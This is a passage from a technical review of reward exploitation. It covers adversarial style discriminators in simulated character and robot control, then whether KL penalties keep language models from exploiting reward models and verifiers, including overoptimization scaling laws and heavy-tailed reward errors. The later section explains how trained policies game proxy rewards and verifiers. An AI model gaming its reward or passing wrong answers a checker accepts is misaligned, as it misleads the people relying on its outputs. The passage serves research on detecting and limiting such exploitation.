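In the first two rows, the new policy reached the target slightly better than the co-trained one but showed none of the intended style, so monitoring only the task return would not have revealed the problem. Four styles (crossover, skip, flicking the legs and neutral walking) account for nearly all of the drop in average return. For these styles, the frozen reward seems to have interfered with the task as well.

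The results also varied greatly between random seeds. Style accuracy for the zombie walk was 0.649 with a standard deviation of 0.563, and for crossover it was 0.320 with a standard deviation of 0.554. If each figure comes from three runs, as in the paper's single-clip tests, one run at 0.96 and two at 0 would give the crossover result, and two successes and one failure would fit the zombie result. A frozen discriminator can therefore lead a policy to the right style, but success seems to depend on which high-scoring behavior the policy finds first.

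Mu and colleagues also observed that the frozen discriminator's accuracy fell as the new policy trained, and they interpreted this as the policy exploiting the discriminator's errors. Accuracy would also fall if the policy were becoming a better imitator, but these policies mostly lacked the intended style, so the discriminator was increasingly classifying motion as real when it did not resemble the discriminator's data.

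On other tasks, the frozen discriminator lowered the task return much more. The first three rows below use recordings of running, and the last uses three seconds of walking, jogging and running.

| Task | Task reward only | AMP, co-trained | AMP, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 0.901 | 0.634 | 0.243 |
| Target location | 0.615 | 0.737 | 0.101 |
| Dodgeball | 0.277 | 0.233 | 0.204 |
| Target speed | 0.905 | 0.904 | 0.158 |

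All four results with a frozen discriminator are lower than those with no style reward. Mu and colleagues attribute this to the discriminator giving incorrect rewards on unfamiliar inputs, which leads the policy into behavior unsuited to the task. Under AMP's weights, a policy that found a motion with the full style reward could collect 0.5 per step while ignoring the task. With an ideal co-trained discriminator, the average style reward can't exceed 0.75, but a frozen one has no such limit. The dodgeball result adds little evidence about freezing, since the co-trained version also failed.

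A further experiment removed the task reward and trained policies to imitate single clips. The average tracking error was 0.246 with a frozen discriminator and 0.046 with a co-trained one, so the style reward from a frozen discriminator can fail even when no task competes with it. Freezing the discriminator increased the error least for walking, from 0.028 to 0.044. The error rose from 0.043 to 0.419 for a cartwheel and from 0.011 to 0.285 for crawling.

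Mu and colleagues conclude that adversarial priors can't be reused effectively, even for identical tasks. Their experiments support this for a new policy trained with the discriminator from the end of one AMP run. They did not test a discriminator trained against many different policies, which would have been exposed to more kinds of bad motion. They also did not start the new policy from the old one, where the discriminator's scores should be most reliable.

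### A frozen discriminator with a limited policy

*ASE* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2022) reused a frozen discriminator with much better results. It trained a character with a sword and shield in two stages. In the first, a *low-level policy* learned to control the joints by imitating 187 motion clips, about 30 minutes in total, against a discriminator trained alongside it. The policy also received a *latent code*, a list of numbers that selects a skill such as running or swinging the sword. In the second stage, a *high-level policy* learned new tasks by choosing these codes six times per second, without directly controlling the joints.

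During ASE's second stage, both the low-level policy and the discriminator were fixed. The discriminator supplied a style reward with a weight of 0.1, and the task reward had a weight of 0.9. Earlier work on AMP had found that policies tend to exploit fixed discriminators, but ASE found that the low-level policy restricted the character's behavior enough to largely eliminate this.

Most of the regularization in ASE therefore probably came from the low-level policy, which turned any code from the high-level policy into something close to the recorded motions. All the codes lay on the surface of a sphere, so the high-level policy couldn't output one far from those used in training. But it could still switch skills too abruptly, so without the style reward the character was prone to jitter and made extraneous movements. The discriminator served to smooth these transitions, a much easier task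 than keeping an unrestricted policy near natural motion.

The first stage may also have produced a better discriminator. This discriminator trained against a policy that performed many skills, switched between them and started 10 percent of its episodes from a random fall. An AMP discriminator sees only what one policy does while learning one task. Peng and colleagues compared motions with and without the style reward on video but did not measure the difference. They also did not try the frozen discriminator on a policy that controls the joints directly, so their results can't separate the effect of the low-level policy from that of a broadly trained discriminator.

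Limiting the policy also lowered most task scores. When Peng and colleagues trained policies from scratch without the low-level policy, those policies did better than ASE on four of the five tasks, often by moving unnaturally. The largest difference was in reaching a target location, where they scored 0.67 compared with 0.45 for ASE. ASE did better at touching a point with the tip of the sword, scoring 0.75 compared with 0.56.

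Like a KL penalty, this arrangement rules out some behavior no matter how high its reward, because ASE's high-level policy can't choose a motion that the low-level policy doesn't produce. But within those limits, ASE doesn't penalize the high-level policy for using a rare skill all the time.

### How SMP keeps its reward frozen

Score-Matching Motion Priors (SMP) replaces the discriminator with a *diffusion model*, which learns to predict the random noise added to real examples. In SMP, the examples are clips of ten consecutive frames of recorded motion, and the model finishes training before any policy exists.

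The frozen model then scores the policy's motion in four steps.

1. Take the last ten frames of the policy's motion, x.
2. Add random noise ε to get a noisy version, √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε, where a number a between 0 and 1 sets how much of the original remains.
3. Ask the diffusion model to predict the noise. Its prediction is ε̂.
4. Measure the squared error ‖ε̂ − ε‖² and convert it to a reward between 0 and 1.

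The reward is

r_SMP = exp( −w · average of ‖ε̂ − ε‖² )

where w sets how quickly the reward falls as the error grows. The average covers three fixed noise levels.

The error measures naturalness because the model expects natural motion underneath the noise. If the policy's motion is unnatural, the model mistakes part of the motion itself for noise and predicts wrongly. A simple case makes this exact. Suppose the data contain only one motion, m. A perfect model attributes every difference from m to noise, and its squared error is

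‖ε̂ − ε‖² = a / (1 − a) · ‖x − m‖²

The error is the squared distance from the recording, multiplied by a factor that depends on the noise level. When a is 0.9, there is little noise and the factor is 9, so even small flaws matter. When a is 0.1, the factor is about 0.11, so only large differences have much effect. An ideal AMP discriminator gives 0 to every motion outside the data, but SMP's reward is higher for a slight limp than for violent rattling, so it can guide a policy toward better motion.

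Real data contain many motions, and a real model is unreliable on inputs unlike its training examples. Adding noise helps with this too, because heavy noise hides most of the difference between a strange motion and a natural one, making the input more like what the model has seen. Mu and colleagues found that low noise levels are sensitive to jitter but less reliable far from the data, while high levels are more reliable but less precise. They therefore use levels 8, 15 and 22 on a scale of 50 for each reward. When they used one randomly chosen level per reward instead, the average error on three clips rose from 0.060 to 0.105, and policies meant to do a backflip often stood still or fell backward.

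The network is fixed, but the scale of the reward can still change during training because SMP divides the error at each noise level by its running average. Removing this step raised the average error on three acrobatic clips from 0.057 to 0.176.

SMP used one diffusion model for all 12 styles and had an average style accuracy of 0.962, the same as AMP with a separate co-trained discriminator for each style. SMP's average task return was 0.879, and its error on single clips was 0.046, the same as AMP's. SMP did much better than AMP at steering (0.914 compared with 0.634) and dodgeball (0.733 compared with 0.233). Some of that advantage may come from tuning, because Mu and colleagues chose SMP's reward weights separately for several tasks but kept AMP's at 0.5. SMP was least accurate on the skipping style, at 0.646 (standard deviation 0.350), compared with 0.985 for AMP.

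### NEAR changes the noise level during training

In *Noise-Conditioned Energy-Based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)*, Diwan, Urain and colleagues (2025) had already used noise to build a reward before training the policy. Their network learns an *energy function*, which scores how close each pair of consecutive states is to the data. It learns a version for each of many noise levels. At high levels, the noise spreads the recorded motions over a wide region, so even a policy that still moves poorly gets useful feedback. At low levels, only motion very close to the recordings scores well.

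SMP averages several noise levels at every step, but NEAR uses one at a time. NEAR starts with the most noise, moves to a lower level when the policy's return has risen enough, and goes back a level if the return falls too far.

NEAR's results were close to AMP's on walking, where both methods had a pose error of 0.51, and on running, where NEAR's error was 0.62 and AMP's was 0.65. NEAR did worse than AMP with a single clip. Its error was 0.66 on a mummy walk, compared with 0.41 for AMP, and 0.78 on a spinning kick, compared with 0.58. Diwan and colleagues explain that NEAR has to model the whole distribution of natural motion, which is hard with so little data, while AMP's discriminator only has to separate two sets of samples. SMP's good results on single clips suggest that not every frozen prior has this weakness.

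NEAR's rewards also change during training, even though its energy functions are frozen. After a switch to a lower noise level, part of the policy's motion may lie where the new energy function is unreliable, and the return often drops. The rewards also shift because NEAR compares each one with the policy's average over its last three updates. Its advantage over a co-trained discriminator is that its model of natural motion doesn't depend on the policy.

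### Do these priors resist exploitation?

SMP and NEAR should be harder to exploit than a frozen discriminator, because their training covers the region around the recordings and not only the motions of one old policy. The single-clip tests give some support for this. Policies in those tests were trained on the style reward alone, and the SMP policies reproduced backflips and cartwheels accurately. The same test showed that the frozen discriminator could be exploited.

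But there is much less evidence for these priors than for AMP. Most of it comes from the researchers who developed each method, and nobody has reported a deliberate search for unnatural motions that get high scores from these priors. Backflips failed with a single noise level, which shows that the choice of noise levels can determine whether the reward works. For the box-carrying task, Mu and colleagues also limited the style reward the policy could earn while it was doing the task badly, because the recorded contact between hands and box was imprecise.

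SMP did poorly in an outside test. *EXPERTGEN* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) applied it to eight robot-arm tasks, such as lifting a banana, where the task reward is zero until the robot succeeds. SMP opened a drawer 99.9 percent of the time but succeeded at most 2.1 percent of the time on each of the other seven tasks. The diffusion model that supplied the style reward lifted the banana 69.8 percent of the time when it controlled the arm directly.

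Xu and colleagues don't say what caused the failures, so the failures aren't evidence of exploitation. Training without any prior also failed on all eight tasks, so the SMP policies may never have found the task reward. The settings they list for SMP don't include reward weights, and poorly chosen weights could have had the same effect.

Their own method limits the policy much as ASE does. It uses the frozen diffusion model as a controller and trains a second policy to choose the random noise from which the controller generates actions. The method succeeded on 52 to nearly 100 percent of attempts, depending on the task. On these tasks, restricting the robot to actions from a pretrained model worked far better than rewarding it for resembling that model.

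### A fixed target without a reward for variety

A frozen prior such as SMP resembles a reference policy because it is trained in advance and then stays fixed, and many policies can use it without the original data. But it compares motions rather than actions, so it keeps discouraging an unnatural gait for as long as the gait lasts. Xu and colleagues tested a version that is closer to a reference policy. Their diffusion model predicts which actions the demonstrations would contain in a given state, so the reward compares actions in that state, as a KL penalty does.

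Both versions omit the policy's own log-probability, the term in a KL penalty that rewards variety, so neither is a full KL penalty. SMP's score for a motion doesn't fall as the policy repeats that motion. Mu and colleagues report that their policies can settle on a small subset of skills, especially when the dataset is large.

A co-trained discriminator discourages repetition because it lowers a motion's score when that motion becomes more common in the policy's behavior than in the data. A frozen prior would need a separate estimate of how often the policy performs each motion, updated as the policy changes, to have the same effect.

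## How can a policy exploit a discriminator that is still being trained?

When a policy finds an unnatural motion that scores well, a discriminator trained alongside it usually lowers that score soon afterward, but only if the discriminator can distinguish the motion from the data. The policy can still exploit differences that the discriminator's inputs leave out, a reward formula that favors longer or shorter episodes, and the delay before each discriminator update takes effect. In other cases, training fails because the discriminator gives the policy no useful signal for improving.

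The style reward can help distinguish these two kinds of failure. If a wrong motion gets as much reward as the intended one would under the same discriminator, the policy is exploiting the reward. If the intended motion would get more reward but training never finds it, the problem is *failed optimization*. Better exploration can fix failed optimization, but it tends to make exploitation worse. Researchers rarely publish the rewards for both motions, so the diagnosis often depends on indirect evidence.

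### Features the discriminator doesn't receive

AMP's discriminator receives joint velocities as well as two consecutive poses, even though two poses 1/30 of a second apart already imply the velocities. When Peng and colleagues removed the velocities, a character that was supposed to learn a roll tended to hold a fixed pose on the ground instead. A joint turning at 90 degrees per second moves only 3 degrees between the two poses, so a network can easily fail to distinguish a moment of the roll from the same pose held still. The character was probably exploiting the discriminator, since the held pose resembles part of the recording, but they did not report the pose's style reward. Including the velocities largely solved the problem.

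*ADP* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared two discriminators that received different descriptions of the same reference motions. The AMP discriminator received joint poses, joint velocities, and the positions of the hands and feet. The Adversarial Dynamics Priors (ADP) discriminator received the velocity of the robot's center of mass, its angular momentum, the forces on its feet, and which feet were on the ground. Lee and colleagues then pushed a simulated humanoid hard enough to change its velocity instantly by 3 m/s and measured how long it took to recover, adding a fixed time penalty for each fall.

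| Training | Recovered without falling (percent) | Recovery time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward, no reference data | 5.5 | 10.52 |
| AMP | 73.4 | 4.76 |
| ADP | 91.4 | 2.48 |
| ADP without contact forces | 82.0 | 3.32 |
| ADP without angular momentum | 45.3 | 6.74 |
| ADP without contact indicators | 30.5 | 8.82 |

After a sideways push, the AMP policy regained its speed, but its body kept swaying by 10 to 15 degrees for almost two seconds. The swaying continued because the style reward did little to discourage it, not because the policy was exploiting the discriminator. The reward had little effect because a push changes momentum and contact forces before it changes the joint angles much.

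ADP and AMP differ in more than their features, because ADP's discriminator also receives the commanded velocity, the tracking error and eight time steps at once. With only one time step, ADP recovered from 28.1 percent of pushes, far fewer than AMP. ADP doesn't check whether the joints move naturally, so a policy could have the right momentum and an odd posture.

A policy can exploit a discriminator that isn't given the command, because the wrong skill can still earn style reward. *Push the Limit* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a full-size humanoid to stand, turn in place, walk and run. With one discriminator for all four skills, the robot nearly stood still when commanded to turn. Standing earned style reward because it was in the reference data, and the task reward barely distinguished it from turning.

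In theory, retraining the discriminator should correct a policy that neglects a skill. Suppose each skill makes up a quarter of both the data and the commands. A policy that stands when it should turn spends half its time standing, so an ideal AMP discriminator would give a reward of 0.56 for standing and nearly 1 for turning. Huang and colleagues used a different loss, but it should also lead to a higher reward for the neglected skill. A real discriminator may not learn this difference well enough, and the policy gets the higher reward only if it tries turning.

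Huang and colleagues solved the problem by training a separate discriminator for each skill. Only the commanded skill's discriminator supplies the style reward, so standing no longer scores well when the command is to turn. *T-GMP* (2026) instead gives a single discriminator a map of the terrain, because standard AMP may merge styles meant for different terrain. Li, Hutter and Krause (2025) write in *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations* that labels like these limit the loss of variety to motions within the same category. A policy with a separate discriminator for running could therefore still learn only one of several recorded ways to run.

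### Rewards that pay for surviving or giving up

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) showed that a reward formula can favor the wrong behavior even if the discriminator is optimal. When an episode ends, the policy normally receives no further reward, so ending is worth 0. If the policy would earn the same reward at every step by continuing, and the discount factor γ is 0.99, continuing is worth 100 times that reward. The table gives the value of continuing for a poor imitation, which the discriminator rates as 20 percent likely to be real, and for a perfect one, which it rates at 50 percent.

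| Reward | Continuing, poor imitation | Continuing, perfect imitation |
|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | +22 | +69 |
| AMP (2021) | +36 | +75 |
| log D | −161 | −69 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | −139 | 0 |

With the first two rewards, a policy gains by prolonging the episode, however badly it moves. Under log D, even a perfect imitator would gain by ending the episode early, while under the log-odds reward only a poor one would.

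Kostrikov and colleagues illustrated the survival bonus with an expert that reaches a goal in two steps. A policy that goes back once and repeats the first step takes four steps. With the reward −log(1 − D), the backward step gets 0 because the expert never takes it, but the repeated first step still gets a positive reward. The detour has a return of 2.44, compared with 1.78 for the direct route, so the reward favors looping. Retraining the discriminator doesn't change this because these rewards already come from the optimal discriminator for the looping policy.

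They also trained a simulated one-legged hopper with a discriminator that always output 0.5. This gave a constant reward of 0.69 per step and used no demonstrations, yet the hopper earned about a third of the expert's reward and did better than one trained by supervised copying of the expert's actions. A good result in an environment that rewards survival therefore doesn't prove that the discriminator learned anything.

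Negative rewards cause the opposite problem. Huang and colleagues found that their humanoid learned to end episodes early to avoid a negative style reward. They changed the reward to exp(tanh(αx)) − e⁻¹, where x is the discriminator's score and α sets its scale, which keeps the reward between 0 and about 2.35. The change replaces an incentive to fall with a survival bonus, which suits a running robot but would be wrong for a task the robot should finish quickly.

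A more general remedy is to learn the reward for ending an episode. Kostrikov and colleagues add an artificial *absorbing state* after the end of each episode and let the discriminator score it like any other state. If the demonstrations end by reaching a goal, the absorbing state also appears in the expert data, so finishing earns a reward. They tested this on a robot arm that had to reach a block in as few steps as possible, using 600 human demonstrations. With the reward −log(1 − D) and no absorbing state, the arm failed completely, but with their full method it quickly learned to imitate the demonstrations.

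This remedy would change little in AMP. Motion clips end because the recording stops, not because the actor falls, so the data contain no absorbing states. An ideal discriminator would therefore give absorbing states a reward of 0, which AMP's policy already receives after a fall.

Another option is to give every episode the same length. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) fixes episodes at 1,000 steps for simulated robots but not for simple video games, where a fixed length significantly reduced performance. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) proposes a new reward formula for tasks that can end in several ways, and reports that it outperforms existing formulas on such tasks.

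The survival bonus may also explain AMP's failed front flip, where the character shuffled forward to avoid falling. Suppose an attempted flip earns 0.6 per step but ends in a fall after 20 steps. With the discount factor of 0.95 that Peng and colleagues used for single clips, the attempt has a return of 7.7, while shuffling for 0.4 per step without falling has a return of 8.0. A successful flip at 0.75 per step would return 15, but to find it the policy would have to go through many attempts that earn less than shuffling. If this explanation is right, the policy shuffled because it failed to find the better behavior, and the survival bonus made that failure more likely.

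That link is an interpretation. Peng and colleagues describe the shuffle only as a local optimum, a behavior that small changes don't improve. They note that methods that track a recording frame by frame can avoid such behavior by ending an episode when the pose strays too far. Ending the episode would also remove the reward for surviving with the wrong motion. But the survival bonus can't be the whole explanation, because AMP learned a backflip with the same reward formula, and in the same tests the front flip was also the hardest motion for the tracking method.

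### When the discriminator wins too easily

If the policy's motions differ greatly from the data, a discriminator quickly learns to reject all of them. According to Li and colleagues, this often happens early in training and is especially harmful on rough terrain and in manipulation tasks, where useful behavior is already hard to find.

AMP's reward becomes flatter as the policy moves away from the data. For an ideal discriminator, the reward is 0.17 for a motion that is 10 times as common in the policy's behavior as in the data, 0.020 at 100 times, and 0.002 at 1,000 times. Going from 1,000 times back to 100 raises the reward by only 0.018. Under a KL penalty with a β of 0.25, which matches equal AMP weights close to the data, the same change reduces the penalty by 0.58. A real network can also output scores below −1, and AMP then clips the reward to 0.

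Image generators learn by differentiating through the discriminator, so a flat score gives them almost no gradient. AMP's policy receives the style reward only as a number. If every motion it tries gets a style reward of 0, the policy can't learn from that reward which motion was slightly better, and only the task reward guides the update.

A new policy that has not yet found natural motion fails to optimize the style reward, because that reward is flat far from the motion data. A trained policy that moves away from the data to earn a large task reward reaches the same flat region, where the style reward no longer gives it a gradient back toward the data.

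The usual remedy is a *Wasserstein* loss, based on how far one distribution would have to move to match the other. It trains the discriminator to score the data as high as possible and the policy as low as possible, but limits how steeply the score can change. With a maximum slope of 1, a motion one unit from the data can score at most 1 lower than the data, and a motion three units away at most 3 lower, so the score can keep falling with distance.

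Another problem is that Wasserstein scores have no natural upper or lower limit. *HumanMimic* (2023) sets the style reward to exp(D), and its first version produced scores so extreme that the reward was nearly zero and the policy didn't learn natural motion. A score of −10, for example, gives a reward of about 0.00005. *HumanMimic* therefore adds a soft limit on the scores. Huang and colleagues limit them with tanh, as does *Learning Vision-Driven Reactive Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots* (2025). But tanh also flattens, rising only from 0.995 at 3 to 0.999 at 4, so a discriminator with large enough scores can saturate again. In the soccer paper, the robot still moved more naturally with the Wasserstein loss than with AMP's least-squares loss, which captured only the general style.

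A discriminator can also stop being informative when the policy is close to the data. In *Generalized Animal Imitator*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that a four-legged robot quickly learned a credible gait from an adversarial reward, but the reward then gave too little detail, which led to unstable training and a loss of variety. They added a reward for tracking the recorded joint angles and foot positions, and their method had a joint-angle error of 0.08 rad², compared with 0.17 for a purely adversarial baseline. The weight on tracking depended on the average adversarial reward, but removing this schedule raised the error only to 0.10, so the tracking reward probably mattered more than the schedule.

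### Cues unrelated to style

The discriminator learns to separate two sets of samples, and it may do this using differences unrelated to style. As the policy improves, the useful differences disappear and the discriminator relies more on irrelevant ones. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed et al., 2019) demonstrated this with a simulated robot arm that learned from camera images and 100 human demonstrations.

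Żołna and colleagues used adversarial imitation to train a robot arm to lift a red block. This worked until they added two irrelevant blocks to the scene. The discriminator then memorized the blocks' starting positions in all 100 demonstrations, so it could identify the expert perfectly whatever the arm did. Its scores for those demonstrations approached 1, but it scored 25 new demonstrations as more likely to come from the policy than from the expert. The arm performed much better when training episodes began with block positions copied from the demonstrations.

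Their remedy, TRAIL, uses the first 10 frames of each episode, when the arm has done so little that any difference between the expert's frames and the policy's is probably irrelevant to the task. If the discriminator can tell these frames apart at least as well as chance, TRAIL reverses the discriminator's loss on them, which trains it to stop using the irrelevant cue. With the extra blocks, TRAIL scored about 180 out of 200, compared with about 30 for the same method without this constraint.

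General-purpose regularization was not enough. Another method of limiting how sharply the discriminator's output can change helped slightly but still failed with the extra blocks. TRAIL also needed random changes to the images, such as cropping and altered brightness. Without them, its score fell to about 10.

The block-position case is an optimization failure, because the arm can't change where the blocks start. A policy can exploit an irrelevant cue only if it controls that cue. For example, if every demonstration showed the arm on the left side of the table, the policy could raise its score just by staying there. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) similarly argues that irrelevant cues can lead a policy to states that don't correspond to any meaningful behavior.

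Motion discriminators may have similar cues, since a human actor can make movements that a simulated character can't reproduce. Lee and colleagues may have seen an example when they extended ADP's window from 8 to 16 time steps and the success rate fell from 91.4 to 33.6 percent. They attribute the drop partly to small timing differences between the full simulated robot and the simplified physical model that produced the reference data. These differences add up over a longer window, so the discriminator may have used them to identify the policy even when it moved well.

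### When the discriminator falls behind

A policy can also exploit a discriminator that has not yet learned from the policy's latest behavior. But a discriminator that learns too fast saturates, so designers have to balance these two risks. AMP does this with a replay buffer, several discriminator updates per round and a gradient penalty.

The replay buffer keeps old exploits from working again, but it slows the discriminator's response to new ones. AMP collects 4,096 samples per round and its buffer holds 100,000, so each round supplies only about 4 percent of a full buffer. If the policy in the earlier walking-and-running example suddenly switched from copying the data to always running, an ideal discriminator trained on the buffer would lower the reward for running only from 0.75 to about 0.67 after one round.

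Kostrikov and colleagues use a buffer for the policy's training as well, which reduces the experience needed by a factor of about 10 on average. They recompute each stored reward with the latest discriminator whenever the policy trains on it, so an exploit stops earning high rewards, even in old experience, once the discriminator has learned to reject it.

Updating the discriminator more times per round helps it catch up with the policy. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a single update per policy step leaves the discriminator undertrained and the reward open to hacking. Its method therefore uses several updates, replay buffers, and a limit on extreme rewards. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) warns that if the discriminator instead improves too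 quickly, the policy is left without a useful signal.

The gradient penalty limits how much the policy can gain before the discriminator adapts, and in AMP this penalty is strong. A slope of 0.5 around the reference samples adds 1.25 to the discriminator's loss, which is large compared with the total loss of 2 for a discriminator that outputs 0 for everything.

When Peng and colleagues removed the penalty, performance became unstable, the motions had visible flaws, and many skills took much longer to learn. Removing the velocity features mattered only for some motions. These results are consistent with a cycle in which the policy briefly exploits one motion that the discriminator overrates, then another. The policy is exploiting the discriminator each time it gains reward this way, but its failure to settle on natural motion is a failure of optimization.

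AMP penalizes the slope of the discriminator's score only at the reference samples, so the score can still be steep around the policy's own motions. Huang and colleagues penalize the slope at both the reference samples and the policy's samples, to smooth the score across the whole range of motion. They did not report testing this change by itself.

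## Does a KL penalty stop language models from exploiting their rewards?

A KL penalty works well against exploits that the reference policy would almost never produce, such as gibberish that a reward model happens to score highly. It gives much less protection against exploits that the reference already produces occasionally. In some experiments the penalty cut exploitation to almost nothing, and in others it made no measurable difference. Many recent recipes for training reasoning models omit the penalty, and their results suggest that it also serves to preserve a model's abilities and keep training stable.

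### The reference policy, reweighted by reward

For a given prompt x, the optimal policy under a KL penalty is, as before, the reference policy reweighted by reward:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read this formula as Bayesian updating. The reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and π* is the posterior.

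Taking the logarithm of π* and rearranging gives

E r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

Z doesn't depend on the policy, so maximizing the penalized reward is the same as minimizing the divergence from π*. A style reward also pulls the policy toward a target distribution, but its target is the data distribution, whereas π* is the reference policy shifted toward high reward.

Korbak and colleagues argue that this target matters even when the reward is perfect. Without the penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or on several if they tie. A model that always writes the same excellent story has lost variety, even though it hasn't exploited the reward. Their Bayesian reading also separates the problem of choosing a bad target π* from the problem of failing to reach it in training.

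The formula implies that the penalty protects more against exploits the reference rarely produces than against ones it produces often. Suppose β is 0.1 and the reward has a standard deviation of 1 on the reference's outputs, as in the work by Ziegler and colleagues. If the reference produces some kind of gibberish with total probability 10⁻²⁰, the gibberish must score 4.6 standard deviations above ordinary text before π* produces it half the time. An exploit that already makes up 1 percent of the reference's outputs needs an advantage of only 0.46 standard deviations to reach the same share.

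### Exploits that are common under the reference

*GARDO* (2025) applies the same formula to image generators. If two images are equally likely under the reference, the proxy reward alone determines which one the optimal policy produces more often, even if the proxy ranks them incorrectly.

The problem is easiest to see when the reward comes from a *verifier*, a program that checks an answer and returns 1 or 0. Suppose the reference policy answers correctly 40 percent of the time, gives a wrong answer that the verifier accepts 10 percent of the time, and gives an answer the verifier rejects the other 50 percent of the time. The optimal policies are then as follows.

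| Policy | Correct | Wrong but accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| Optimum, β = 1 | 58% | 15% | 27% |
| Optimum, β = 0.5 | 70% | 18% | 12% |
| Optimum, β = 0.1 | 80% | 20% | 0% |

One accepted answer in five is wrong at every β. The penalty can keep the policy from producing more accepted answers, but it can't separate the correct ones from the wrong ones, because they have the same reward. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) describes the optimum as a filter because the share of wrong answers among accepted ones is the same for the policy as for the reference.

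To test how far real training departs from that prediction, they then trained a very small model on 64 single-digit multiplication problems, with a verifier that also accepted one wrong answer per problem. Before reinforcement learning, about 13 percent of accepted answers were wrong. After training without a KL penalty, the share fell to 2.5 percent when each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem. It averaged 16 percent when the verifier accepted the same wrong answer on all 64, though the ten runs varied widely. With a learning rate three times as high, the share in the same-answer case rose by 60 percentage points.

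Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the parameters that all the problems share. Rewarding a wrong answer on one problem makes the model more likely to give it on every problem, and rejecting it on one makes the model less likely to. A policy held at the KL optimum would have avoided the large rise but kept more of the isolated errors, which unpenalized training mostly removed.

### True reward against distance

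*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the best-known measurements of exploitation in language models. Human judgments were too expensive to collect throughout training, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, were trained on those labels. Gao and colleagues then trained policies on a proxy's score and measured the gold score during training.

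The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score closely followed

R = d · (a − b · log d)

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. The curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). If a is three times b, for example, the peak is at a KL divergence of about 55 nats. Larger proxy models had a smaller b and about the same a. Reducing b by a quarter in this example would move the peak to about 400 nats and double its height, so a better reward model allows much more optimization before the true reward falls.

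Gao and colleagues ran most of these experiments without a KL penalty. When they added one at various strengths, the gold score at a given distance from the initial policy didn't measurably improve. The penalty made training settle closer to the initial policy, much as stopping early would. It also raised the proxy score at a given distance, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores.

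Stopping early is still useful, since a policy near the peak is better than one far past it. But the result means the penalty did not steer the policy toward real improvements. The result calls for caution, because Gao and colleagues saw signs that it could be particularly sensitive to training settings. They also used PPO, a training algorithm that already limits how far each update moves the policy, so even their runs without a penalty had some restraint. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) counts both this limit and early stopping as implicit forms of KL regularization.

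The same curve fits methods that train on preference data without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments as the true reward and found that the curve had half the error of a quadratic fit.

Gao and colleagues also used their formula to predict the benefit of retraining the reward model on the policy's latest outputs, as happens automatically with a co-trained discriminator. If the total distance d is split into k equal stages, each with a fresh reward model, the predicted final gold score rises by b · d · log k. This increase was calculated rather than measured, and it assumes that a and b stay the same in each stage.

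*ODIN* (2024) found a similar trade-off with response length, which reward models often overrate. A larger β kept responses from growing too long, but it also kept the policy closer to the initial model and lowered its win score against that model. Once the researchers capped the reward, changing β had little effect. Long answers are ordinary text, so a penalty on unusual text can prevent them only by restraining every other change too. *ODIN* instead trains the reward model with two outputs, one for length and one for quality, and discards the length output before reinforcement learning.

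### Rare responses with enormous rewards

In the cases so far, the KL penalty has kept the policy from using sufficiently rare exploits. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the penalty can fail to do this if the reward has a *heavy tail*, meaning that the probability of a reward above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

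Their construction takes the responses with rewards above t and raises their total probability to c/t. This adds roughly c or more to the average reward, however large t is. The KL cost is approximately

(c/t) · log( (c/t) / P(reward > t) )

Suppose P(reward > t) is 1/t², a heavy tail, and c is 10. With t = 1,000, the policy produces responses with reward above t 1 percent of the time, and the KL divergence is about 0.08 nats. With t = 1,000,000, it produces them once in 100,000 responses, and the divergence is about 0.00015 nats. The policy gains at least 10 in average reward for almost no penalty, while nearly all its responses are the same as before. A χ² penalty would stay at about 100 in both cases. If the tail is exponential instead, the KL divergence stays close to 10 nats however extreme the responses are.

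If the errors in the reward have a heavy tail and the true reward doesn't, some policies have an arbitrarily high proxy reward but almost no KL divergence from the reference policy and no more true reward than it has. This doesn't mean that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that both the reward and the divergence would grow, which would allow real improvement. They are more pessimistic about training that holds the divergence at a fixed target, as an adaptive β does, because the policy can then gain reward only by making its exploits more extreme.

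They also prove that if the errors and the true reward are light-tailed and independent of each other, and the true reward has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true reward grows without bound as β approaches zero. The independence condition probably fails in practice.

To see which case applies, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. The scores of 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat looked approximately normal, and therefore light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best sequence they found 1 percent of the time would diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats and gain only 0.026 in reward. The heavy-tail failure is therefore a risk with future rewards, but it doesn't explain the exploitation that researchers have already seen. It also can't happen with a verifier that returns 0 or 1, because a bounded reward has no tail.

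### Where the reward model is reliable

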